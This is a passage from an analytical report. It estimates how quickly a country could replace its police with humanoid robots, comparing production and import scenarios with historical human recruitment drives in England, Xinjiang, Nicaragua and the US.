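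If the world already built 5 million humanoids a year, installation would limit how fast the country could field them. The country could receive 150,000 robots in three months, but installing them would take about 17,000 people a year, judging by the set-up fees that makers charge now. Building even more robots would then hardly help.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula's most important assumption is that robots can do an enforcer's job, including making arrests, which today's robots can't do. Even in factories, where the work is repetitive and nobody resists, humanoids are "only half as efficient as humans", according to a report by the German think tank MERICS. If police robots were also half as efficient, the police target would need 300,000 of them and take 4.4 years instead of 3.6. But buying more robots wouldn't make up for their being unable to restrain people.

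The count should therefore start on the day factories begin making a robot that can do the work. The later that day comes, the larger the industry will probably be. If the base-case growth continued and a capable robot entered production in mid-2029, factories would already be making 800,000 humanoids a year, and replacing the police would take 1.1 years from then. Slow progress in software delays when a ruler can begin, but it also shortens the time people have to react afterwards. This assumes that factories can switch to the capable model without losing output. If the new robot needs complicated hands that no supplier makes in bulk, output might start again from a few thousand.

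Robots already in service on that day also count. A country that owned 20,000 suitable ones would need only 5,000 more for the core force, which would take about eight months instead of almost two years. Under the base case, the world's stock is still small. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gave an early forecast that the total number of humanoids ever installed would pass 100,000 by 2027. The example country needs one and a half times that number for its police alone, and most of the installed robots were built for other work.

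The formula also assumes that the country gets the same share every year, that the government can pay, and that nobody interrupts the supply. An embargo in the third year would cause a serious shortfall, because most of the robots arrive toward the end. In the base case the country receives 8,200 robots in the first year, 20,700 in the second and 52,200 in the third. After three years, more than four fifths of the wait, it has only 81,000 of the 150,000 it needs.

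### Makers and importers

The base-case share of 10 percent is generous to an importer. Chinese customers bought 78 percent of the humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in Yeniçağ, which left about 5,500 for everyone else. An importer would have needed almost half of those to get a tenth of the world's output.

The table compares a country that imports 0.6 percent of the world's robots, equal to its share of the world's people, with one that imports 2 percent and one that builds its own. In the two import cases, world output stops growing at 3 million robots a year.

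| Country | Core | Ordinary policing | Contested territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own | 2.1 years | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Imports 2% of world output | 3.4 | 5.9 | 20 |
| Imports 0.6% of world output | 4.8 | 11.7 | 59 |

Once losses are counted, the smallest importer would never have enough robots to replace its police, because its fleet would stop growing at 90,000 even if each robot lasted five years.

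The row for the maker assumes that the country spends eight months converting a car plant, then builds a robot an hour around the clock, or 8,760 a year, and doubles output every nine months. The hourly rate comes from the American company Figure, which says it went from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days and has delivered over 350 of its latest model. But IDC counted only dozens of shipments from Figure in the first half of 2026. Both counts could be right if most of the robots stayed with the company, but the gap is a reason to treat the hourly rate as the line's capacity, not its actual yearly output.

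Most countries would start more slowly. In July 2026, Musk called Tesla's Optimus robot "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made", according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). If the example country had to spend two years building a plant, replacing its police would take at least five years.

A country that makes its own robots would still have to import most of the reducers and magnets. By the time it had replaced its police, it would be building 147,000 robots a year, which would take about 880,000 planetary reducers, nearly a third of what the world makes now.

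China is the only country that could supply its police with robots from its own factories today. Replacing its roughly 4.2 million officers with one robot each would take five years if China kept buying 78 percent of world output and output kept growing at its current rate. That would require world output to reach about 5 million robots a year by 2031, more than current plans to expand reducer production allow.

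### How long it takes to recruit people instead

A government that wants more enforcers can also hire them, but careful recruitment is slow. Britain's Home Office reports that police forces in England and Wales recruited 46,504 officers between November 2019 and March 2023. Most of them replaced people who left, so the force grew by only 20,951, to 149,572 (Home Office, *Police officer uplift, England and Wales, quarterly update to 31 March 2023*, 2023). The example country has almost exactly that many police. At the same rate of hiring, a new force of 150,000 would take 11 years to recruit, even if nobody resigned.

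Governments in a hurry recruit and train people faster by lowering their standards. The US government said in January 2026 that its immigration agency, ICE, had grown from 10,000 to 22,000 officers and agents, most of them hired in about four months. The agency offered $50,000 signing bonuses, removed age limits and cut training from six months to around six weeks, according to Government Executive's *ICE more than doubled its workforce in 2025* (2026). DW reports that the agency cut training from 16 weeks to eight.

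The claim of 12,000 new ICE agents is doubtful. Federal personnel data showed that ICE had hired 7,114 people and lost 1,746 since January 2025, a net gain of 5,368, according to NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem's Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents*. The agency did not explain the difference. The share of recruits who graduated from the academy also fell steeply as hiring sped up, according to internal records described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

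On 26 February 2025, Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, and his wife and co-president, Rosario Murillo, swore in 30,000 hooded "volunteer police" at a single ceremony in the capital. About 50,000 people had joined within several weeks, according to The Tico Times (2025). Divergentes' *Behind the Hood* reports that preparations had begun months earlier, when the government ordered public employees and party loyalists to training camps in the mountains. Former colleagues recognised some of the hooded volunteers as civil servants, and social media users identified a judge.

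The next table scales these drives, and the hiring of assistant police in Xinjiang, by population to a country of 50 million. The robot figures use the base case, without losses or delay.

| Source of enforcers | What happened | Same pace in a country of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2019–2023 | 46,504 recruits in 41 months | 11,000 a year |
| Xinjiang, from 2016 | About 64,000 recruits in about a year | 140,000 a year |
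| Nicaragua, 2025 | About 50,000 volunteers in several weeks, after months of preparation | 360,000 within a year |
| Robots | Base case | 8,200 in the first year, 52,200 in the third |

Robots would overtake British-style recruitment in the second year. Recruiting as fast as Xinjiang did would fill the ordinary police target in about 13 months, at least two and a half years before robots would. Conscription could be faster still for contested territory. About 650,000 people turn 18 each year in a country of this size, so conscripting two age groups would supply more than a million enforcers.

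The people a government can recruit this quickly are often the most likely to refuse orders. A Nicaraguan recruit whom the news site Confidencial calls Rigoberto said the government had forced him to train with police for a week, and that the trainers told him to be ready to defend the government in the streets against "coup plotters". A ruler could hardly count on him to shoot at a crowd. Thousands of those who took the oath in the capital came from other parts of the country, and security experts told Confidencial that the main purpose was intimidation.

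Carefully chosen recruits might be more reliable, but screening takes time and leaves fewer candidates. A ruler who began replacing police with robots would probably also hire people, first to do the work until the robots arrive, then to supervise and repair them. For at least the first three years of the base case, these recruits would have to put down any uprising largely without the robots.
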